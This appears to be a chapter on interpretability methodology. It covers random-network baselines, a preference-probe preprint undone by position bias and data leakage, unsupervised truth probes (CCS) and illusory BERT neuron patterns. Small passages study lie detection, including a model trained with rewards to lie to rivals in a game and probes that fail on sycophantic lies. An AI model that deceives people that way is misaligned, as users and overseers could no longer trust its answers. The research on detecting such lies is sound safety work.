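Each token contributes a fixed amount, $w \cdot e(x_t)$, so the probe is a classifier that adds up word scores. Even with random embeddings, training can give "terrible" a negative score and "wonderful" a positive one. Random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so training can adjust one word's score with little effect on the others.

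Random layers above the embeddings don't necessarily destroy this information. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a random square matrix $W$. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so a new probe on the layer's output with weights $w' = (W^{-1})^{\top} w$ gives exactly the old score, because $w' \cdot (Wh) = w \cdot h$. Real layers also mix tokens and apply functions that lose information. However, in transformers such as BERT and Pythia, each block adds its output to its input, so much of the original signal reaches the last layer.

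### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

The same problem affects methods that use no labels. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to explain by hand, so researchers often automate the explanations. A language model looks at text on which a feature is active and writes an explanation. It then receives new examples with certain tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. The AUROC of those judgements is the feature's interpretability score.

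Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on training. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of each model. One version used the weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weight matrices with random ones of the same mean and variance; one of these kept the trained embeddings, and the other randomised them too. As a control, they kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

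In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The control's score fits the explanation of word scores above, because its fresh noise breaks the link between a token and its vector. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had also found that automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

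Other interpretability researchers replied that the scoring accounts for part of this result. Many SAE features respond to a single token, and "active on this token" is about the easiest explanation to write and check. Heap and colleagues displayed a random sample of features from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, including one for the word "trainers" and one for "papers". Features like these can appear as readily in a random network as in a trained one.

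The paper's data support the reply. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still scored well, a difference that is not visible in the average score.

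The scoring can't fully account for the result, though. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well by several standard measures that don't involve written explanations. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure already present in language, or perhaps make activations sparser, and their experiments on toy data give some support to both ideas. They leave open which matters more in transformers.

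In chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, whereas a concept such as a knight fork need not appear so directly in the input. If so, a network with random weights should be a harder baseline to beat for properties that can be identified from a few words than for properties that depend on how the parts of an input relate.

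The preprint was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. ICLR accepted it as a poster in 2026 under a new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which attributes the problem to the metrics. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs find no more in trained models than in random ones.

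### Choosing the null

Each null keeps some properties of the original experiment and destroys others, and a test can only detect what the null destroys.

| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The link between inputs and labels | Do the activations predict the label at all? |
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Everything the network learned | Did training make the property easier to read? |
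| Random blocks, trained embeddings | What the embeddings learned | What the later layers learned | Is the property easier to read after trained blocks than after random ones? |
| Random rotation of the activations | Lengths and angles | The meaning of individual numbers in the activation | Is this particular neuron special? |

Comparing a probe with probes trained on shuffled labels guards against scores inflated by tuning thresholds and layers, but it would not have caught the error in the film-review experiment. The activations of the BERT with random weights do carry information about sentiment, so a probe trained on them would still beat probes trained on shuffled labels.

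Rotating the activations is a useless test if rotation doesn't change the statistic. A rotation multiplies every activation $h$ by a matrix $Q$ that preserves lengths and angles, so $(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$. An ordinary linear probe with weights $Qw$ therefore does exactly as well on the rotated activations as one with weights $w$ did on the originals. Every null statistic then ties with the observed one, and $p$ is 1 however strong the finding. Rotation is a sensible test for a claim about a single neuron, meaning one number in the activation. If single numbers in the rotated activations predict the property as well as the neuron does, the neuron isn't special.

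The choice of random weights can also affect the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that Pythia models with matched random weights resembled the trained models more than the untrained models did, especially in the size of the SAE features' activations. They suspect this is because training changes the scale of the weights. A team that compares a trained network only with its untrained starting point may therefore mistake a difference in scale for learned structure.

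A trained network can beat a well-matched random network even if none of its later layers computes anything about sentiment. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that people use in similar ways, such as "awful" and "dreadful". A probe that has seen only "awful" in its training sentences can then handle "dreadful" as well, which it couldn't do with random embeddings. A classifier that uses pretrained word vectors might do just as well, so the team still needs that baseline. Beating the random network also doesn't show that the model uses the property.

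## A preference probe that fell from 95% to 65%

A comparison with random networks can also expose a different kind of error, in which the correct answers come from the test itself. A 2026 preprint had two such errors, and its author introduced a third fault while correcting them.

In *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) asked whether a language model's activations show which of two replies people prefer. The model was the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Ouro is a looped transformer, meaning it sends its activations through the same stack of layers repeatedly, up to four times in this version. After each pass, every token has an activation of 2,048 numbers.

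The preferences came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Each item is a pair of conversations with the same prompt but different replies, with a label showing which reply a human annotator preferred. Kirin left Ouro unchanged and trained three classifiers on its activations. The single-reply probe is linear and labels one reply at a time as preferred or rejected. The relational probe is also linear but takes the difference between the two replies' activations. The third classifier, the evaluator, is a network of about 5 million parameters that takes both replies and outputs one score, which is positive if the network predicts that the first reply was preferred.

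| Accuracy of | Version 1 (April 2026) | Version 2 (July 2026) | Version 3 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Relational probe | 84.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| Single-reply probe | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.9% |

Version 1 concluded from the first column that Ouro stores preference mainly as a comparison, because methods that saw both replies did well and a probe that saw only one did worse than guessing. Version 2 added an erratum before the unchanged manuscript and kept a weaker form of the conclusion. Version 3 withdrew the evidence for that weaker conclusion.

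The paper is a single-author preprint on one model family. Version 1 had passed only the author's own checks. Kirin found the first two errors in an audit during follow-up work, and the draft of version 3 also had an outside review.

### The preferred reply always came first

In version 1's test of the evaluator, the preferred reply came first in all 8,552 pairs, so a classifier that always picks the first reply would score 100%. Kirin had already seen this happen with an early evaluator, which gave every pair a score of about +13 and was right every time on both training and test data. Swapping the replies exposed the problem, because the score stayed at +13. Kirin then randomly swapped half of the training pairs but left the test pairs in their fixed order.

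The repaired evaluator did respond to the replies, but it still favoured whichever came first. When Kirin reran the test, the evaluator's accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second.

Splitting the score into two parts shows how much of it depends on order. Let $A$ be the preferred reply, $B$ the rejected one, and $s(A,B)$ the evaluator's score when $A$ comes first. Define

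$$c = \frac{s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2}, \qquad o = \frac{s(A,B) + s(B,A)}{2}.$$

Swapping the two replies flips the sign of the content part $c$ but leaves the order part $o$ unchanged, so the two scores are $s(A,B) = o + c$ and $s(B,A) = o - c$. The order part averaged +1.26 across the test set, and in version 2's audit it was about one and a half times as large as the content part.

For example, a pair might have an order part of 1.26 and a content part of −0.5, which wrongly favours the rejected reply. The test's fixed order puts the preferred reply first, so the score is 1.26 − 0.5 = +0.76. Because the score is positive, the test counts the pair as correct despite the evaluator's error on content. If the rejected reply came first, the score would be 1.26 + 0.5 = +1.76, and the evaluator would pick the rejected reply.

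The evaluator picks the preferred reply when it comes first if $c > -o$, and when it comes second if $c > o$. Its content part favors the preferred reply if $c > 0$, which was true of 64.7% of pairs in version 3. In version 2's audit, the evaluator picked whichever reply came first, in both orders, on about 75% of pairs.

Reaching 64.7% accuracy takes two runs of the evaluator per pair, one in each order, and a subtraction to cancel the effect of order. A user who ran the evaluator once on each pair in random order would get about 57%, the average of 94.9% and 19.2%. A stricter rule that counts a pair only if the evaluator is right in both orders would give at most 19.2%.

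Language models that act as judges have the same weakness, which researchers call position bias. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models choose between a correct and an incorrect mathematical proof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that flipping the order of replies lowered one reward model's score on an instruction-following test from 75.8 to 29.6.

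There is no standard way to report such results. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives the accuracy in each order and the average of the two, while *FormalRewardBench* requires the right answer in both orders. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a swap-and-average procedure that scores each pair in both orders, aligns the two preference scores to the same reply, and averages them. Applied to the evaluator's scores, this procedure keeps only the content part.

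### Why the order check passed

Version 1 did include a check on order, the flip test, which scored 100 pairs in both orders and correlated the two sets of scores. If an evaluator's score depends only on content, swapping the replies should reverse the score's sign, giving a correlation of −1. The observed correlation was −0.94, which version 1 presented as evidence that the evaluator was sound.

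A correlation can't detect a constant offset, because adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged. Suppose three pairs have content parts of −1, 0.5 and 2, and the order part is always 1.26:

| Content part | Score, preferred reply first | Score, preferred reply second |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.26 | +2.26 |
| 0.5 | +1.76 | +0.76 |
| 2 | +3.26 | −0.74 |

The correlation between the last two columns is exactly −1, yet the evaluator is right on all three pairs when the preferred reply comes first and on only one when it comes second. An offset of 100 would give the same correlation. The real correlation fell slightly short of −1 because the order part varied slightly between pairs.

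The correlation also doesn't use the annotators' labels, so an evaluator whose content part was unrelated to human preference could pass just as easily. The check was good at catching the failure that had prompted it, a score that ignores the replies altogether, but Kirin also used it to certify accuracy.

Two other results from the same flip test did reveal the offset. The two scores for a pair should add up to about zero, but their sum averaged +2.51. The score should also change sign when the replies are swapped, but it did in only 25% of pairs. Version 1 reported both numbers and attributed them to a scorer bias that it said did not affect accuracy as long as the order stayed the same. The erratum calls this interpretation "exactly wrong", because a constant order is what lets the offset inflate accuracy.

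Figures from outside the experiment also gave reason to doubt the 95.2% accuracy. Version 1 put disagreement among annotators at 25–30% and the accuracy of ordinary reward models on this dataset at 72–75%, so such a high score from a small network on frozen activations was surprising. Version 1 explained the score by saying that the evaluator measured consistency with Ouro's own internal values instead of agreement with people. But the test labels were the annotators' choices, so the score measured agreement with people, whatever information the evaluator used from the activations.

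The offset also explains what looked like a collapse in training. Kirin trained the evaluator for five epochs (passes through the training data) and ran the flip test after each. Halving the average sum of the two scores gives the average order part:

| Epoch | Training accuracy, random order | Test accuracy, preferred reply first | Average order part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 83.3% | +0.52 | −0.92 |
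| 2 | 64% | 95.2% | +1.26 | −0.94 |
| 3 | 67% | 89.5% | +0.82 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 69% | 67.2% | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| 5 | 69.9% | 62.4% | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Test accuracy rises and falls with the order part. At epoch 2, where test accuracy peaked, content accuracy was only 64.7%. By epochs 4 and 5 the offset had almost gone, so the fixed-order test was measuring mostly content, and accuracy was 67.2% and 62.4%. Most of the 33-point drop therefore came from the offset disappearing, with little change in how well the evaluator judged replies. Version 1 had attributed the peak to a lucky learning-rate schedule and the later fall to overfitting.

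The training accuracies had been much closer to the truth. Kirin spent seven days and eight training runs trying to get past 70%, then saw the 95.2% and decided that random swapping had made the training figures misleadingly low. Version 1 advised other researchers to evaluate with a fixed order.

The cause of the offset is less clear. Version 1 describes randomly swapping the replies during training, but the erratum says the preferred reply always came first. The training accuracy of 64% at epoch 2 fits version 1 better, since an offset that large would have pushed training accuracy far higher if the preferred reply had always come first. The architecture allowed an offset either way. Its input was a difference that changed sign when the replies were swapped, but Kirin had removed the constant term only from the first normalisation step, so later layers could still add one.

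### Pairs on both sides of the split

The two linear probes had a different problem, a leak between the training and evaluation data. Kirin made two rows from each pair and divided the rows at random between training and evaluation, so many pairs had one row in each set. This raised the relational probe's accuracy and pushed the single-reply probe's accuracy below chance.

For the relational probe, the two rows were the difference $\Delta = h_A - h_B$, labelled yes, and its negative $-\Delta$, labelled no, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the preferred and rejected replies. Suppose $\Delta$ is in the training set and the probe fits it with a score of $w \cdot \Delta = +2$. If $-\Delta$ is in the evaluation set, its score is automatically −2, so the probe correctly classifies it as no, even if it has learned nothing general about preference. Version 1 had presented this sign reversal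 as a safeguard, but it made the leak as effective as possible.

For the single-reply probe, the two rows were $h_A$, labelled yes, and $h_B$, labelled no. Both conversations contain the same prompt, so the vectors have a large shared part $m$, and we can write them as $h_A = m + d$ and $h_B = m - d$. If $h_A$ is in the training set, the probe can fit it by giving the shared part a high score, say $w \cdot m = 1.7$ and $w \cdot d = 0.3$, for a total of 2. The rejected reply, $h_B$, then scores 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, and the probe wrongly answers yes. Because the two rows always have opposite labels, memorising one tends to produce the wrong answer on the other.

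Version 1's probe was fitted on 1,000 examples, fewer than the 2,048 numbers in a single activation, so it could match almost any set of labels. According to the erratum, 74% of the single-reply probe's evaluation rows had their partner in the training set. If the probe was at chance on the other 26%, its overall accuracy of 21.75% implies that it was right on only about 12% of the leaked rows. If the same share of rows leaked for the relational probe, its 84.5% implies about 97% on those rows. Both figures are what we would expect from probes that had mostly memorised their training data.

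Kirin called the below-chance result the pivotal finding of version 1. Even without the leak, the result would have been weak evidence for the conclusion, because reversing the probe's answers would have made it right 78% of the time, so single replies would have contained the information. In the erratum, Kirin says the error was hard to suspect because the result looked "interestingly *bad*" rather than too good.

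Accuracy far below chance usually points to a fault in the design. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) shows that this can happen in brain imaging when researchers balance an experiment as a whole but ignore that balance when they split the data. In a simple case with five examples of each class, removing one example for testing leaves four of its class and five of the other. A classifier that always guesses the more common class in its training data will therefore be wrong every time.

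Splitting the data by pair fixes the leak by keeping both rows of a pair in the same set. For version 2, Kirin used 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 for evaluation, with an automatic count of pairs that had rows in both sets. The relational probe fell to 56.5% and the single-reply probe rose to 54.2%. A random-network control would probably also have revealed the leak, because a probe can memorise random activations and would have had a similarly suspicious score on them.

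The effect of splitting by source varies a lot between datasets. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) tests classifiers on small images of cells cut from larger ones. When all crops from one source stayed on the same side of the split, accuracy fell from 97.14% to 96.18% on one dataset and from 90.48% to 78.40% on another, although differences in what the slides contain may explain part of the larger drop. Splitting by row is common in some fields. Of the 30 waste-classification studies reviewed in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), 20 split individual images without grouping them and 9 did not describe their split.

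Even a count of crossings depends on correct identifiers. The follow-up paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), adopted splitting by source item as a rule, but a later version reports that 195 colliding IDs had crossed one of its splits. The affected probe scored 66.9% on that split and 62.7% on one without the colliding IDs.

### A correction that cut off the replies

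The erratum in version 2 made two checks mandatory: splitting by source item and scoring both orders. Kirin points out that each check misses the error that the other catches. The corrected linear probes passed both checks but were still wrong because the new analysis cut off the ends of long conversations.

The reply comes at the end of a conversation, so if the shared prompt is long enough, cutting both conversations to the same length removes both replies. The remaining texts are identical, and no method can tell from them which reply people preferred. This happened to 615 of the 8,000 held-out pairs (7.7%). Another 34 pairs were identical for other reasons, bringing the total to 649 (8.1%).

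For an identical pair, the difference $\Delta$ is zero, so the relational probe's score is also zero. The effect on accuracy depends on how the scoring handles ties. If each identical pair counted as half right, version 2's 56.5% corresponds to 57.1% on the other pairs. If each counted as wrong, it corresponds to 61.5%, which is the value in version 3. The match may be a coincidence, since cutting the replies also removed text from pairs that remained different and would have affected the training pairs in the same way.

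The single-reply probe loses less accuracy to identical pairs. It gives both members of such a pair the same answer, so it is always right on one and wrong on the other. Leaving those pairs out would raise version 2's 54.2% only to about 54.5%. The same fault could therefore shrink the gap between the two probes, which was the basis for version 2's conclusion.

Neither mandatory check could have found the pairs whose two inputs were identical. Such pairs can sit entirely on one side of the split, and scoring them in both orders gives a content part of exactly zero. Counting the pairs with identical inputs would have found them.

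### Whether preference is stored as a comparison

Version 2 still held that preference is easier to read from a comparison than from a single reply, because the relational probe was ahead by 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 3.3. In version 3 the gap is larger, at 6.6 points. Yet a gap of any size between these two probes can't show that preference is relational. The relational probe's score is

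$$w \cdot (h_A - h_B) = w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B.$$

The right-hand side is a score for reply $A$ minus a score for reply $B$, and each score depends only on its own reply. Scoring each reply separately with the relational probe's weights and comparing the scores therefore gives exactly the same accuracy. A linear probe that succeeds on differences has thus found a property of individual replies.

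The relational probe does better because its task is easier. Suppose $w$ gives the two replies to one prompt scores of 5 and 4, and the two replies to another prompt scores of −4 and −5, with the preferred reply scoring higher in each case. Comparing the scores within each pair identifies the preferred reply both times. Labelling each reply alone with a threshold of zero is right for the 5 and the −5 but wrong for the 4 and the −4, an accuracy of 50%. Each prompt shifts the scores of both its replies by the same amount, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shift.

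Version 2 included a fairer comparison, which used the single-reply probe's scores to rank the two replies in each pair. That probe was 55.5% accurate, and the relational probe's lead shrank to 1.0 point, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.95. Even this lead is between two probes that score each reply separately, one trained to label replies and the other to rank them.

A preference is relational if no method that scores each reply separately can reproduce it. The clearest example is a cycle, in which people prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. If each reply gets a single score, at least one of these comparisons will come out wrong. Testing for relational preferences requires a nonlinear method that takes both replies as input together, and an equally flexible baseline that scores each reply separately.

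The evaluator's 64.7% is inconclusive, although the evaluator is nonlinear and beats the relational probe's 61.5%. The evaluator also learns how much weight to give each token, whereas version 1's linear probe averaged over them, so its higher score may come from extracting more information from each reply. The result also doesn't depend on Ouro's loops. In the follow-up paper, Kirin found that a similar probe reached 56.8% on a non-looped transformer.

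For version 3, Kirin added a nonlinear test of the relational claim. The difference was +0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so it remains unresolved whether there is a small advantage or none. Either way, the difference is far smaller than the 63-point gap between relational and single-reply probes on which version 1 based its conclusion.

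## Explanations tested on one kind of input: truth probes and BERT neurons

In Kirin's first test, the preferred reply always came first, so a high score could mean that the evaluator had detected either the preference or the position. This ambiguity can affect a finding even if its data split, threshold and baselines are sound. When two properties coincide on every input in a study, no analysis of those inputs can show which one a probe or neuron responds to, so researchers also need inputs that have only one of the properties.

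### A search for truth without labels

An ordinary truth probe needs statements labeled true or false, and people can't reliably supply those labels for questions they can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

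CCS starts by writing each question $q$ twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is $x^+$ and "Are cats mammals? No" is $x^-$. The researcher records the model's activations on both texts, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. This removes the difference that all the pairs share, which is the last word. Finally, the researcher trains a linear probe $p$ to give each text a score between 0 and 1, minimising the average over all pairs of

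$$\underbrace{[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither score is near zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.25. The method's answer is "yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above 0.5.

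Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. Their averages leave out one model whose training had included most of the datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, with the threshold set so that half the answers fall on each side | 67.2% |
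| CCS | 71.2% |
| First principal component of the differences within pairs | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

The CCS loss doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, so CCS could never score below 50%. With 400 independent test questions, this choice would raise the accuracy of pure guessing only to about 52%. But the methods based on asking the model directly didn't have this advantage.

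Two further tests seemed to support the claim that CCS finds truth. A probe trained on one dataset often worked about as well on another, even when the answer words changed from "yes" and "no" to "positive" and "negative". Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But according to a footnote, starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers.

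Burns and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR in 2023, so it had passed conference review.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a preprint mainly from Google DeepMind, showed that the CCS loss is not specific to truth. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if a question has any chosen property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 otherwise. A probe that gives $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ makes both losses zero, because its two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero. Its answer to every question is $h(q)$.

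A second theorem covers probes with less extreme scores. Replacing a pair's scores of 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss changes because it favors scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected that asymmetry and proved that reversing the answers to any set of questions leaves the corrected loss unchanged.

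The theorems show that such probes exist as functions. Whether a linear probe can express them and training can find them depends on the model's activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on three models. They used CCS and two standard methods that don't use the consistency loss: principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, which sorts activations into clusters.

The first experiment added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt about a film review. With the original prompts, all three methods (CCS, PCA and k-means) classified the reviews well on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With the added words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS did so with 100% accuracy in many of its 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

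The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which Farquhar and colleagues had chosen at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion and failed on the review itself. Suppose the review is positive but Alice thinks it is negative:

| The probe detects whether the last word matches | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" | Loss | Answer |
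|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Alice's opinion | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative |

In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it never stated her opinion of the text being classified. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

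These failures depended on the model and the dataset. The random words had less effect with T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and Alice's opinion had a clear effect there only when the prompt repeated it several times. On a topic-sorting dataset, PCA and k-means found the right answer in Chinchilla despite "Banana" and "Shed", because the answer changed the activations more than those words did. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. The original results already suggested this, since PCA came within 1.1 percentage points of CCS without using the consistency loss.

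The 71.2% is still a valid measurement. But Burns and colleagues had not tested prompts in which a second conspicuous property varied between questions independently of the right answer. Their misleading examples came before the question and gave no competing answer to it. The transfer tests changed the task but added no such property either, so a probe that detects the most prominent feature could pass all of these tests.

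### Replies to the critique

Burns had anticipated part of this objection a year earlier in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. The post argues that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns expected that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many groups and characters believe, and each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth.

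The experiment with Alice can also be read another way. If everyone copies Alice, then "I think it is negative" may accurately report what the speaker in the prompt thinks, whatever the review says. More generally, a model that has learned only to continue human text may have no beliefs apart from those of the speakers it imitates, in which case it makes no sense to ask what it secretly knows. On this reading the model isn't being dishonest, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to use CCS as a lie detector, because they still get Alice's opinion. This reading also doesn't apply to "Banana" and "Shed", which nobody in the prompt believes.

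Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their probe may detect whether two words in the prompt are the same, without representing Alice's beliefs at all. Distinguishing these possibilities would require prompts that express her opinion in different words. They also use logistic regression with labels as a ceiling and say it worked well in all their experiments. But they report its accuracy on its own training data, which a probe can fit by memorising, as Kirin's first probes probably did. Their plots are better evidence that Chinchilla still represented the reviews' sentiment, since they show some separation by sentiment within the larger groups.

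Later attempts to fix CCS start from the same diagnosis. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as removing the most salient difference within each pair, the answer word, and then finding the next most salient difference, which may not be knowledge.

### Truth probes with labels

If the words "Banana" and "Shed" are random, they don't predict the label, so training with labels rules them out. Labels don't rule out a property that coincides with truth throughout the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a game to isolate this problem. The prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a player asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On trials with allies, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials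 could be detecting either.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A truth probe trained on the ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival trials, averaged over three training runs. An AUROC this low means the probe ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of trial, its AUROC on the rival trials was 1.000. A researcher who saw only the first probe's result might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

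The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. Because the prompt states the secret value, the probe may just be reading a copy of it. Probes trained only on allies don't always fail. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the truth, they scored 0.815 and 0.969. But ally trials can't distinguish good probes from bad ones. In another model, two probes had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials, yet their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

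A truth probe that works on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. When "not" was added to the same kind of statement, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they consistently scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled the negated statements well. A team that tested only affirmative statements would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

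Some truth probes do hold up on new inputs. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier that uses only the statements' wording. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49, about chance. The published probes scored 0.97 on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, so surface wording can't explain their success.

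Transfer from "larger than" statements to "smaller than" statements was much worse. The wording classifier scored 0.00, and the published probes scored 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.55 on the larger one. The wording classifier probably scored zero because changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses the label for the same pair of numbers, so a classifier that has memorized each pair's label is always wrong. The larger model's probe beat the wording classifier but was still close to guessing, so it detects truth poorly on these statements.

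*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar mixture in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. Both new and previously published probes failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the ordinary types. The paper notes that poor transfer by particular probes doesn't rule out a general truth direction that they missed.

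### Neuron 221

Restricted inputs can mislead people who read examples as well as people who train probes. A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), and found a different pattern in each of three datasets. The top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels showed characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

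Anyone who had looked only at the Quora questions could have reported finding a neuron for song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google Research describe this as their own initial impression, so their preprint corrects an interpretation that had not been published.

To measure how common the effect was, the study used about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set held top sentences or a random sample.

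| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most active for one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

The low figure for random sentences shows that the annotators weren't seeing patterns everywhere. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The preprint reports a total of 25 neurons, but its counts for each collection also add up to 25. This suggests that the total counts sets of sentences and that the team examined fewer distinct neurons.

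Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each collection occupies its own part of activation space, and a linear classifier could tell the four apart with high accuracy. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one small neighbourhood and share a topic. That neighbourhood differs between collections. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, and another found 0.56.

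To test the second cause, the preprint measured how closely the distances among top sentences matched the distances to each sentence's nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sets with a pattern averaged 0.026 and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically clear and in the predicted direction, but both scores are too low to support the preprint's conclusion that patterns arise "primarily" from local neighbourhoods.

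Some directions in BERT did have a stable relation to particular words. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, the team checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across five levels of activation. About 27% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend in a typical collection, and 1.9% did in all four. Chance would produce such a trend in about 1 in 60 cases for one collection, and in about 1 in 13 million for all four if the collections were independent. However, the top ten sentences from one collection are a poor way to find these stable directions.

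Researchers have since largely moved from single neurons to SAE features. Many still start by looking at the texts that activate a feature most, so the choice of texts matters just as much. With only English prompts, the "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found would have looked like a detector for the concept.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs by observing its internals only on familiar ones.

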